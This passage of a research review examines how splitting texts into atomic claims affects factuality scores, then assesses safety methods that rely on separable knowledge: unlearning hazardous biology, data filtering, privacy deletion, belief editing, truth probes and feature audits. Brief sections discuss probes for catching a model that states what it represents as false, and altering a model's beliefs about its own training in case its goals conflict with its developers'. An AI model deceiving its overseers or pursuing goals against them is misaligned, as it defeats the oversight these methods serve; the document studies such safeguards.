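Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured this effect on biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models. They split the same texts with six methods. The coarsest method produced an average of 20.0 claims per biography that were supported by the original sentences, while the finest, their own method inspired by logical atomism, produced 42.3. The biographies' FActScores also changed with the method.

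Wanner and colleagues prefer fine splits because they make it possible to locate errors more precisely. They judge a method mainly by counting the claims it produces that the original sentence supports, and they also inspect examples. This count favours finer splits by design, so it can't be used to show that they give a more accurate score. Even the finest method didn't separate the day, month and year of Alfred Hitchcock's death.

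People disagree about the right unit too. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, wrote detailed instructions for splitting German administrative documents and revised them several times. Two people independently split three of the documents, and seven language models split 800. Agreement still varied widely between people, between models, and between people and models. Annotators differed most over how finely to divide sentences containing "and" or "if", and over whether to repeat a condition in every claim it affects. Three documents are too few to estimate how often people disagree, but the result suggests that better instructions may not be enough to make annotators agree.

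Current instructions for splitting a text also differ. EvoTrustRAG's splitter must separate joined statements whenever the evidence could support one part but not the other. *PACE* (2026) defines an atomic fact as one indivisible unit of stored knowledge, rather than the shortest possible fragment, and keeps closely related details together. Under *PACE*'s definition, Eiffel's place and year of birth could reasonably count as one fact.

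Comparisons between models may be more reliable than the scores themselves, as long as everyone uses the same splitter. Min and colleagues ranked 12 models and a set of human-written biographies with two automatic checkers, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99. But both checkers used the same kind of split, so this doesn't show that the ranking would stay the same with a different one.

### Claims that lose their context

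Splitting can remove information that a checker needs. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of a text that credits Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, with a medal at the European Athletics Championships. If the claim about the medal is separated from the description of her as a footballer, a checker could accept it because it matches a page about someone else with the same name.

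They propose adding just enough detail to make each claim clear. If several versions are clear enough, they prefer the one that the most documents could support. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is therefore better than a version that also gives her club and date of birth, which many documents about her would leave out.

Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from model-written biographies of people who share a name. They counted a judgement as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page.

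| Version of the claim | Accuracy on all claims | Accuracy on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| SAFE's revision | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 38.8% |
| Simple request to add context | 76.2% | 33.6% |

Adding context clearly improved the checker's agreement with people, but the checker still misjudged most of the unsupported claims. The simple request gave the highest overall accuracy but often led to more detail than necessary.

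Extra detail can make a checker reject a true claim. In one example, the revised version of "The album was released in 2018" called the album a compilation. If the evidence includes the release date but not the fact that the album is a compilation, the checker may reject the whole claim. In a controlled test, Gunjal and Durrett estimated that unnecessary details could cause this error in 1.7% of claims with SAFE's revision and 9.6% with the simple request.

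*The Warrant Gap* (2026) instead checks each short claim again with the full original claim alongside it, which preserves the context without repeating it in every claim. Modern splitters may also lose less context than earlier ones, since only about 3% of the 410 hand-checked claims needed the surrounding text. But a claim can be clear on its own and still match the wrong person, as Ann Jansson's does.

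### True statements in a misleading text

Even with perfect context, checking claims separately can miss what a text implies by the order of its claims. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) describes a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who then breaks up with him and goes out with John. A text that puts the outing first suggests that it provoked the violence, even though each event happened.

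To test whether checkers notice such changes, the researchers had a language model list the events in each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They then shuffled the events to four different degrees, and the model wrote a new summary one event at a time, treating each event as happening after the previous ones. Of 200 new summaries checked by hand, nearly all changed the story's meaning but kept the events intact.

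The researchers measured how often a method scored an accurate summary above a misleading one; guessing would give 50%. FActScore, using GPT-4o mini, scored 50.45%, while the same model scored 64.23% when it judged the whole text at once. Splitting therefore removed most of the information the model had been using, but judging whole texts was not very reliable either. The test used models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

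Zheng and colleagues then built a method called DoveScore, which checks the order of events as well as the separate claims:

score = a × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − a) × (share of descriptions supported)

Here a is the share of claims that describe events, and the order score is one minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose a text makes five true claims about events and five true descriptive claims, but puts four of the ten pairs of events in the wrong order. Its order score is 0.6, so it receives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5, or 0.8. FActScore would give it full marks. DoveScore reached 65.25% in the test, a large improvement on FActScore but only one percentage point better than having GPT-4o mini judge the whole text.

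This failure occurs partly because the splitter leaves out relations between events. A checker could reject the false claim "Amy went out with John before Mike became violent" if the splitter included it. But the number of possible relations grows quickly. Ten events form 45 pairs, and a full list would also have to cover causes, contrasts and implications that the text never states.

Omissions are harder to turn into claims. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that scores well but never explains how she returned to the line of succession after being excluded. Setting a target number of claims wouldn't solve this, because a text could reach the target with minor details and still omit the most important fact. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit human writing that is nuanced or contains implicit deception.

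### Errors that depend on one another

One mistake in a text can also lead to several others. If a biography wrongly describes Eiffel as a doctor, it may then include a false medical school, hospital and speciality. FActScore counts each of these as a separate error of equal importance.

Min and colleagues found that accuracy fell towards the end of biographies. They suggest that this is because earlier errors lead to later ones and because biographies tend to begin with common information, such as nationality. Their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Errors could spread in this way even if the model stores the facts separately, because it reads its own earlier sentences as it writes.

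Annotators labelled some claims irrelevant because they depended on earlier false ones. The published percentages show that irrelevant claims lower a score just as unsupported ones do. Excluding irrelevant claims would raise ChatGPT's score from 58.3% to about 65%. Some claims were irrelevant for other reasons, but the researchers found that these were rare in ChatGPT's biographies.

Splitting a text can also make the claims depend on each other. Wanner and colleagues found that some methods produce a claim and then repeat it with more detail, as in "Eiffel was born in 1834" followed by "Eiffel was born in Dijon in 1834". The year is wrong, and this one mistake counts as two errors.

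Dependence between claims also makes a score less certain. Suppose a biography has 30 claims, each with a 60% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. If they fall into six independent groups of five, and the claims within each group are either all true or all false, it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 6), or about 20 points. The expected score is 60% in both cases, but treating dependent claims as independent would make a single biography seem much stronger evidence than it is.

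### Measuring the quality of a split

One response to these problems is to assess the split before trusting the score. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, proposes three measures:

- Completeness: the claims together cover everything in the original text.
- Correctness: the original text supports each claim.
- Semantic entropy: the claims differ in meaning instead of repeating one another.

For the third measure, a program groups claims that overlap in meaning and calculates the entropy of the claims' distribution across the groups. Four claims score zero if they all fall in one group, and the maximum possible for four claims if each falls in its own. The measures need to be used together, because a splitter that returned the original sentence unchanged would score perfectly on the first two but zero on the third. In Huang's tests, one small model had by far the highest entropy, but only 10.8%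 of its claims were faithful to the original.

*CREDENCE* (2026) identifies a related flaw. Comparing splits by the words they share can treat "X is large" and "X is big" as completely different claims.

Huang doesn't report whether the measures agree with human judges. Huang used the measures to train a splitter, but it didn't improve fact-checking. On a standard benchmark, the best checker scored 74.7% with undivided claims, 73.3% with claims split by GPT-4 and 72.4% with claims split by Huang's splitter.

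### Assessing claims jointly

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) uses a probability model instead of judging each claim separately. It gives each claim a 50% starting probability of being true and each retrieved passage a 99% probability. A language model estimates how strongly the passages support or contradict the claims and one another, and the probability model combines these estimates.

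In their example, one passage supports a claim with a strength of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a strength of 0.9, which gives the claim a probability of 32%. When they add a third passage that contradicts the second, the claim's probability rises to 59%, so it now counts as supported.

The FactReasoner paper compared its method and FActScore with human labels on 157 ChatGPT biographies. With Llama 3.1 70B checking the claims, FActScore's result for a biography differed from the human score by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for FactReasoner. F1, which here measures accuracy on individual claims, was 0.73 for FActScore and 0.83 for FactReasoner. The two methods' average scores across all the biographies were almost the same, at 59% and 60%, so the average hid most of the improvement.

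This substantial gain seems to come mainly from access to more evidence, and probably not from modelling how claims depend on one another. FactReasoner links claims to passages and passages to each other, but doesn't link claims directly. A version that compared each claim only with its own passages had an average error of 23 points. Comparing every claim with all the passages reduced the error to 11 points, and adding links between passages made no further difference.

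A model can also split a claim and judge it in a single process. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) told models to divide a claim, find evidence for each part and then decide about the whole. Across three datasets, this raised the accuracy of four reasoning models by an average of 3.76 percentage points. Standard models gained about half as much, and did worse when checking summaries. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) reports a similar contrast for statements about images. Judging the parts independently fell behind the other methods once a statement had two parts, while letting the model do its own splitting worked best on the longest statements.

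### Triples with qualifiers

In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to keep context attached to a fact without counting the whole fact as false when one detail is wrong. Their example is that France had a population of 64.5 million in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. VeriScore treats this as one claim, so a wrong year makes all of it false. RefChecker breaks it into three triples, two of which have "France's population of 64.5 million" as their subject.

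TriQua uses the triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The checker receives them together but marks errors separately. The triple and the two qualifiers count as three units, so a wrong year gives a score of 2/3. TriQua also counts repeated units only once, which removes some of the double counting that splitting creates.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the same 157 biographies, and on short claims for which the checker already had the evidence. The table shows results with their main model, Qwen3.5-397B:

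| Method | Average gap from human score | Correlation with human score | F1 on short claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 8.5 points | 0.892 | 81.1% |
| VeriScore | 9.0 points | 0.878 | 83.6% |
| TriQua | 8.2 points | 0.893 | 85.9% |
| No splitting | Not tested | Not tested | 86.2% |

TriQua had the smallest gap with all five models tested, but it usually beat the other methods by less than one percentage point. The human scores also depend on the particular split that Min and colleagues' annotators approved. A method can therefore get closer to these scores by counting units as those annotators did, without judging truth any better.

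On short claims, checking the original without splitting it worked best, as in Huang's tests. These tests usually accept a claim only if every part passes, so a true claim with more parts is more likely to be wrongly rejected. If a checker correctly accepts each true part 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will accept a true five-part claim only 77% of the time. Checking a claim whole has the opposite risk of accepting it when the evidence supports only some of its parts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its checker tended to make this error.

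## Which safety methods need knowledge to be separable

Several safety methods for language models depend on separating one piece of knowledge from another. Some change particular knowledge inside a trained model, while others only divide up documents before training or statements in a finished text. The table lists which of the four claims each method needs, what goes wrong if those claims are false, and what developers can still do.

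| Method | Claims it needs | If they are false | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous knowledge after training | Content and independence | The model loses harmless knowledge nearby, or can work out what it lost | Restricting who can use the full model |
| Filtering the training data | None about the model, but harmful and harmless text must be separable | Harmful text stays in, or useful text goes | Filtering smaller pieces of text, and giving sensitive documents only to trusted users |
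| Deleting personal data | Content and independence | The model can still infer the data, or makes errors about other people | Removing the data before training, and blocking certain outputs |
| Changing a belief | Content, and independence for everything the new belief doesn't affect | The old belief returns in some contexts, or other beliefs change | Supplying the information in the prompt or through retrieval |
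| Reading truth from activations | Content, plus a pattern for truth that all topics share | The probe fails on new topics | Using the probe only on topics where someone has tested it |
| Auditing for named features | Content | The audit misses knowledge that has no clear feature | Treating features as leads and testing them by experiment |
| Citing factuality scores | Scoring | A text with a high score misleads people or helps them do harm | Judging the whole text and its likely use |

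None of these methods needs the storage claim unless it works by targeting particular weights.

### Removing dangerous knowledge after training

Developers would like to release models that can teach biology without helping anyone build a weapon. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) turned this goal into a test, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts took out the questions they considered too sensitive to publish, so the rest measure knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind. The paper also introduced an unlearning method, a forerunner of RMU, that pushes a model's internal vectors for hazardous text towards those of a novice. These are the percentages of correct answers, where guessing would give 25%:

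| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU (general exam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, before | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, after | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi 34B, before | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi 34B, after | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

Unlearning also lowered scores on 122 sensitive biology questions that the researchers had kept private. These scores were close to those on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

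The small drop in the average MMLU score hides large drops in some subjects. Zephyr kept its scores in college biology and college computer science but did much worse in introductory virology and computer security. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a 25-point drop in one subject alone would lower the average across subjects by less than half a point.

The researchers had collected biology and cybersecurity text for the model to retain, but the method worked better with general Wikipedia text. Training on text close to the target tended to restore the unlearned material, so the text most likely to protect the model's knowledge of virology was also the most likely to undo the removal. The researchers did not try to remove the chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

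Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how the damage spreads. They use "ripple effect" to mean side effects only. They took 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, found related Wikipedia articles for each, and generated 352,961 questions about them. At each distance from the target topic, they calculated:

side effect = average accuracy before unlearning − average accuracy after

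Eight unlearning methods were tested on Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell most near the target. With most methods it recovered further away, but two caused steep losses at every distance. Some loss near the target is intended, but the benchmark doesn't mark which neighbouring facts are dangerous.

Accuracy fell much less on questions based on Wikipedia articles about the same topics than on the original WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues infer that the methods suppress particular wordings instead of changing how the model represents the concepts. That may be right, but the Wikipedia questions also cover different facts from the WMDP questions, which specialists wrote about weapons, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

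The pattern was nearly identical in three other models, so Rinberg and colleagues attribute it to the unlearning method rather than the model. This seems to conflict with Wybitul and colleagues, who found up to four times less damage in models whose knowledge of biology was more separate. Both findings could be correct, because Rinberg and colleagues compared models with ordinary training, which may entangle biology to a similar degree in all of them, while Wybitul and colleagues changed the training itself.

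Newer methods still face the same trade-off. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that redirecting Zephyr's activations cut its hazardous cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its MMLU score fell by less than one point. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so they presumably still contain the knowledge. The MMLU average again doesn't show whether the model lost harmless knowledge of computer security. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tries to remove hazardous knowledge without interfering with the rest, but still finds a clear trade-off between removal and general ability.

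Even cleanly removing every listed fact might not remove the danger. Barez, Fu and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) that a model may rebuild a lost ability by combining harmless knowledge it has kept. They think it is relatively easy to remove the influence of a specific training example, harder to remove knowledge spread over many examples, and hardest to remove knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts or in combination with other skills.

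Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough information to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but that removing all of high school chemistry would go much too far. This is the problem of deep unlearning on a much larger scale. The smallest set of facts whose removal would block the derivation could easily include facts that every chemistry student needs.

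Barez and colleagues add that removing knowledge could make a model less safe in other ways. For example, a model that has lost knowledge of security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid them. Many studies have also found that a little further training can restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed.

*The WMDP Benchmark* suggests offering the public a model without the hazardous knowledge, and giving the original to approved users after checking who they are and what they want it for. Imprecise removal then does less harm, because an approved virologist who needs the lost knowledge can still get it from the original model.

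### Filtering the training data

Filtering removes documents before a model learns from them, so it works regardless of how the weights store knowledge, but it requires someone to be able to separate harmful text from harmless text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to leave out the kind of biology that WMDP tests. Their filter had two stages:

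1. A program looked for documents with at least two terms from a list based on 24,453 papers about hazardous topics. It flagged about 8.4% of the documents in the main training set.
2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove.

The stronger version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the program had flagged. The weaker version used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, where it removed about 5% of documents instead of 9.4%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training.

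O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects in the filtered models. These models did no better than chance on hazardous questions when they had to rate each possible answer separately. When they could see all the options together, they scored somewhat higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a leading method applied after training that scrambles how a model processes harmful text.

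The higher score may be a sign of real ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. They left out the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, but weaker clues may remain. A model that knew nothing about the subject could use these clues to score above 25% when it saw all the options, but would score at chance when it couldn't compare them. A model that scores only 25% on the full set may therefore have lost both the facts and some of its ability to handle the questions.

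The filtered models also resisted relearning during 10,000 steps of further training on relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The main limitations are that the models were weak by current standards and the tests used multiple-choice questions about a single field.

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but the filtered models still did well when a passage in the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that controls access to its model could use this by connecting the model to sensitive databases only for trusted users.

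Whole documents are often too large a unit to filter. Rathi and Radford (2026) mention in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned some French from short passages in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology.

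They estimate that token filtering made the largest model as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less computation. For filtering whole documents, the figure was about 30 times less. The larger figure appears to lie outside the range of computation they tested, so its exact size is uncertain. But the filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly, while scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects stayed about the same.

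Removing a whole field also makes it harder for a model to distinguish topics within that field. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as an ordinary model, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer could train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but training it to refuse only those about infectious disease would probably be hard.

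Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text has not reliably made models safer. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can produce abuse without any precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also calls filtering effective against some unwanted abilities, and lists cost, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles.

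### Deleting personal data

Privacy laws in the European Union and California let people ask companies to delete their personal data. If a company has trained a model on that data, the request could mean removing the person's documents from the training set, preventing the model from stating the information, or preventing anyone from using the model to infer it.

The company can achieve the first aim by retraining the model without the documents, provided it can find them. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's images should also cover family photographs, or pictures where the person is in the background. Retraining doesn't achieve the third aim, because the model might still infer a person's health from what it learned about similar people who agreed to the use of their data. California's regulators treat such inferences as personal information when a company uses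 them to build a profile of someone.

Blocking the output is closer to a remedy courts already use. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that Google should remove certain results from its search pages in EU countries, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. But Cooper and colleagues point out that a filter may need to keep a copy of the private information in order to recognise it.

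Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because it concerns specific, identifiable data. Single facts are hard to change cleanly, but very little else follows from a private person's email address, so few other facts need to change with it and there are few ways to infer the address once it is gone. Unlearning can still have side effects. One of the methods that Sun and colleagues tested made a model place a German village in New York. Tests on a model can also show only that deletion is probable, which is a legal difficulty because the law treats data as either deleted or not.

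Keeping the data out from the start is simpler. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer removing sensitive personal information from all of its pretraining text. Filtering can't help with information it misses or with requests that arrive after training.

### Changing what a model believes

Developers could also alter a model's beliefs as a safeguard. A model with false beliefs about a dangerous procedure would give useless instructions for it. Barez and colleagues suggest changing or removing what a model knows about its own situation, such as how its developers train it, in case its goals conflict with theirs.

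This requires changing the chosen belief and its consequences without disturbing anything else. Slocum and colleagues came close for plausible false facts by training on many documents, but false facts that contradicted basic knowledge remained fragile.

O'Brien and colleagues had less success with this approach on hazardous biology. They had a language model write two altered versions of the WMDP biology papers, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one radically changed and filled with high school cell biology. They mixed these documents into the last phase of training. Neither version clearly improved on filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions.

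O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. They also think that rewriting each paper separately failed to produce a coherent set of false beliefs. The second explanation fits Slocum and colleagues' results, because all their documents about a fact followed the same detailed description. To falsify a whole field this way, a developer would need a consistent alternative version of it, not just many errors.

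Beliefs about a model's own situation may be hard to change for a similar reason. The claim that nobody tests AI systems before release, for example, contradicts a great deal of public writing about AI, so a model trained to believe it would probably hold that belief as weakly as the false law of gravity. When a developer only needs a model to act on information for one task, putting it in the prompt is easier and simple to reverse, though the model gives up the information more readily when challenged.

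### Reading truth from activations

The simplest probe for truth calculates a score from a model's activations:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation vector, w is a direction the probe has learned, and b is a constant. A positive score means "true". Developers could use such a probe to look for deception by checking whether a model makes statements that it represents as false.

This works only if each statement has a definite status in the model, which is the content claim. The facts don't need to have separate locations or be separately changeable. If the model's answer depends on the wording of the question, a statement may have no single status for the probe to find.

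A single direction also has to work across topics. Suppose that in geography, the activations for true statements differ from those for false ones by (1, 1), and in medicine by (1, −1). A probe trained only on geography would learn the direction (1, 1). Along that direction, the difference in medicine is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so the probe couldn't tell true medical statements from false ones. A probe trained on both topics could learn (1, 0), which works equally well for each. If the difference in medicine were (−1, −1), no single direction would work for both topics.

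Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe detected the less plausible false facts on topics outside its training, which is some evidence that probes transfer, although the probe may have relied partly on the documents' tone. The experiment also used only one small model, so we can infer little from it about how well a probe trained on ordinary facts would detect lies about, for example, a model's own plans.

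The same probe missed every false claim about events after the model's cutoff. If the model had come to believe these claims, a probe that measures belief should miss them, but this makes it unsuitable for checking facts. Such a probe could at best detect statements the model represents as false, so it would miss honest mistakes.

Developers may also need to retest probes whenever they update a model, since further training can narrow the gap between the probes' scores for true and false statements.

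When a probe fails to find knowledge in a model, that is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. The WMDP researchers trained probes to pick the right answer to hazardous questions from the activations of their unlearned models. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer, which the researchers took as a sign that the models had not merely hidden the knowledge. But these probes could detect only linear patterns.

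### Looking for named features

An auditor might search a model for features that stand for deception or biological weapons and check when they become active. This relies on the content claim, because the features have to cover whatever the auditor is worried about. If they don't, the audit will find nothing and the model will look safe.

There is a serious risk that sparse autoencoders will miss knowledge a model has, since they recovered few of the rare directions in tests on artificial data. The absence of a feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. An active feature can still be a useful lead, especially if changing it alters the model's behaviour as expected.

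Named features can work well when some errors are acceptable. Rathi and Radford used them to label medical text for their filter. They started with a published autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B and had language models describe its latents and pick out 600 related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. They required two because single latents were unreliable. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels.

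The labels contained errors, but the resulting filter still removed most of the models' medical ability, because it only had to classify most of a very large number of tokens correctly. An audit for one dangerous piece of knowledge could fail by missing a single feature.

### Using factuality scores as evidence of safety

A developer might present a high factuality score as evidence that a model is safe. This argument depends on the scoring claim, which is weakest when a text misleads through what it omits or how it orders events. The score is most relevant when the main danger is a false statement, such as a wrong dose in medical advice. Even then, the average doesn't reflect how serious each error is, so a text with 50 correct statements and one wrong dose still scores 98%.

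Correct instructions for doing something dangerous are more harmful than incorrect ones, so checking a model's statements for accuracy doesn't measure their risk. Checking whether each statement is harmless can also miss the risk. Cooper and colleagues describe a user who already has most of a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks a model about a single chemical reaction. The answer may be harmless on its own but supply the step the user was missing. Judging the risk would require considering the whole exchange and what the user already knows.

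### Whole subjects and single facts

Whole subjects may be separable enough for safety work even though single facts are not. Suppose each fact in a subject is closely connected to ten others, nine of them in the same subject. Removing one fact then puts ten others at risk. If the subject contains 10,000 facts, removing them all puts at most 10,000 outside facts at risk, or one for each fact removed.

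Safety methods seem to work better on whole subjects than on single facts, but some of that difference may come from when the methods are applied. Rathi and Radford removed most of a model's medical ability with only a slight loss in biology, and selective gradient masking confined much of a small model's biology to a few weights. These experiments controlled what the model learned, or where it learned it, during training, while most of the poor results for single facts come from changing a model after training. When the WMDP researchers removed a subject from a finished model, the model also got worse at harmless virology.

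The tests also differ. Experiments that remove a whole subject usually measure exam scores or how well the model predicts text, and these averages can stay almost the same while the model loses many individual facts. Experiments that edit single facts often check neighbouring facts one at a time, which is a much stricter test. A fair comparison would remove a subject from one copy of a model and a single fact from another, then test the facts neighbouring each in the same way.

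Dangerous knowledge is also rarely a whole subject. If half of the connections from 10,000 dangerous facts led to harmless virology, removing those dangerous facts could put up to 50,000 harmless ones at risk, five times as many as in the first example. Developers can probably remove medicine from a model that doesn't need it, but removing only the dangerous part of virology is much harder. A private person's email address is a single fact, yet it may be easier to separate than either because little else depends on it. The difficulty therefore seems to depend more on how many connections link the removed knowledge to the rest than on how much knowledge is removed.
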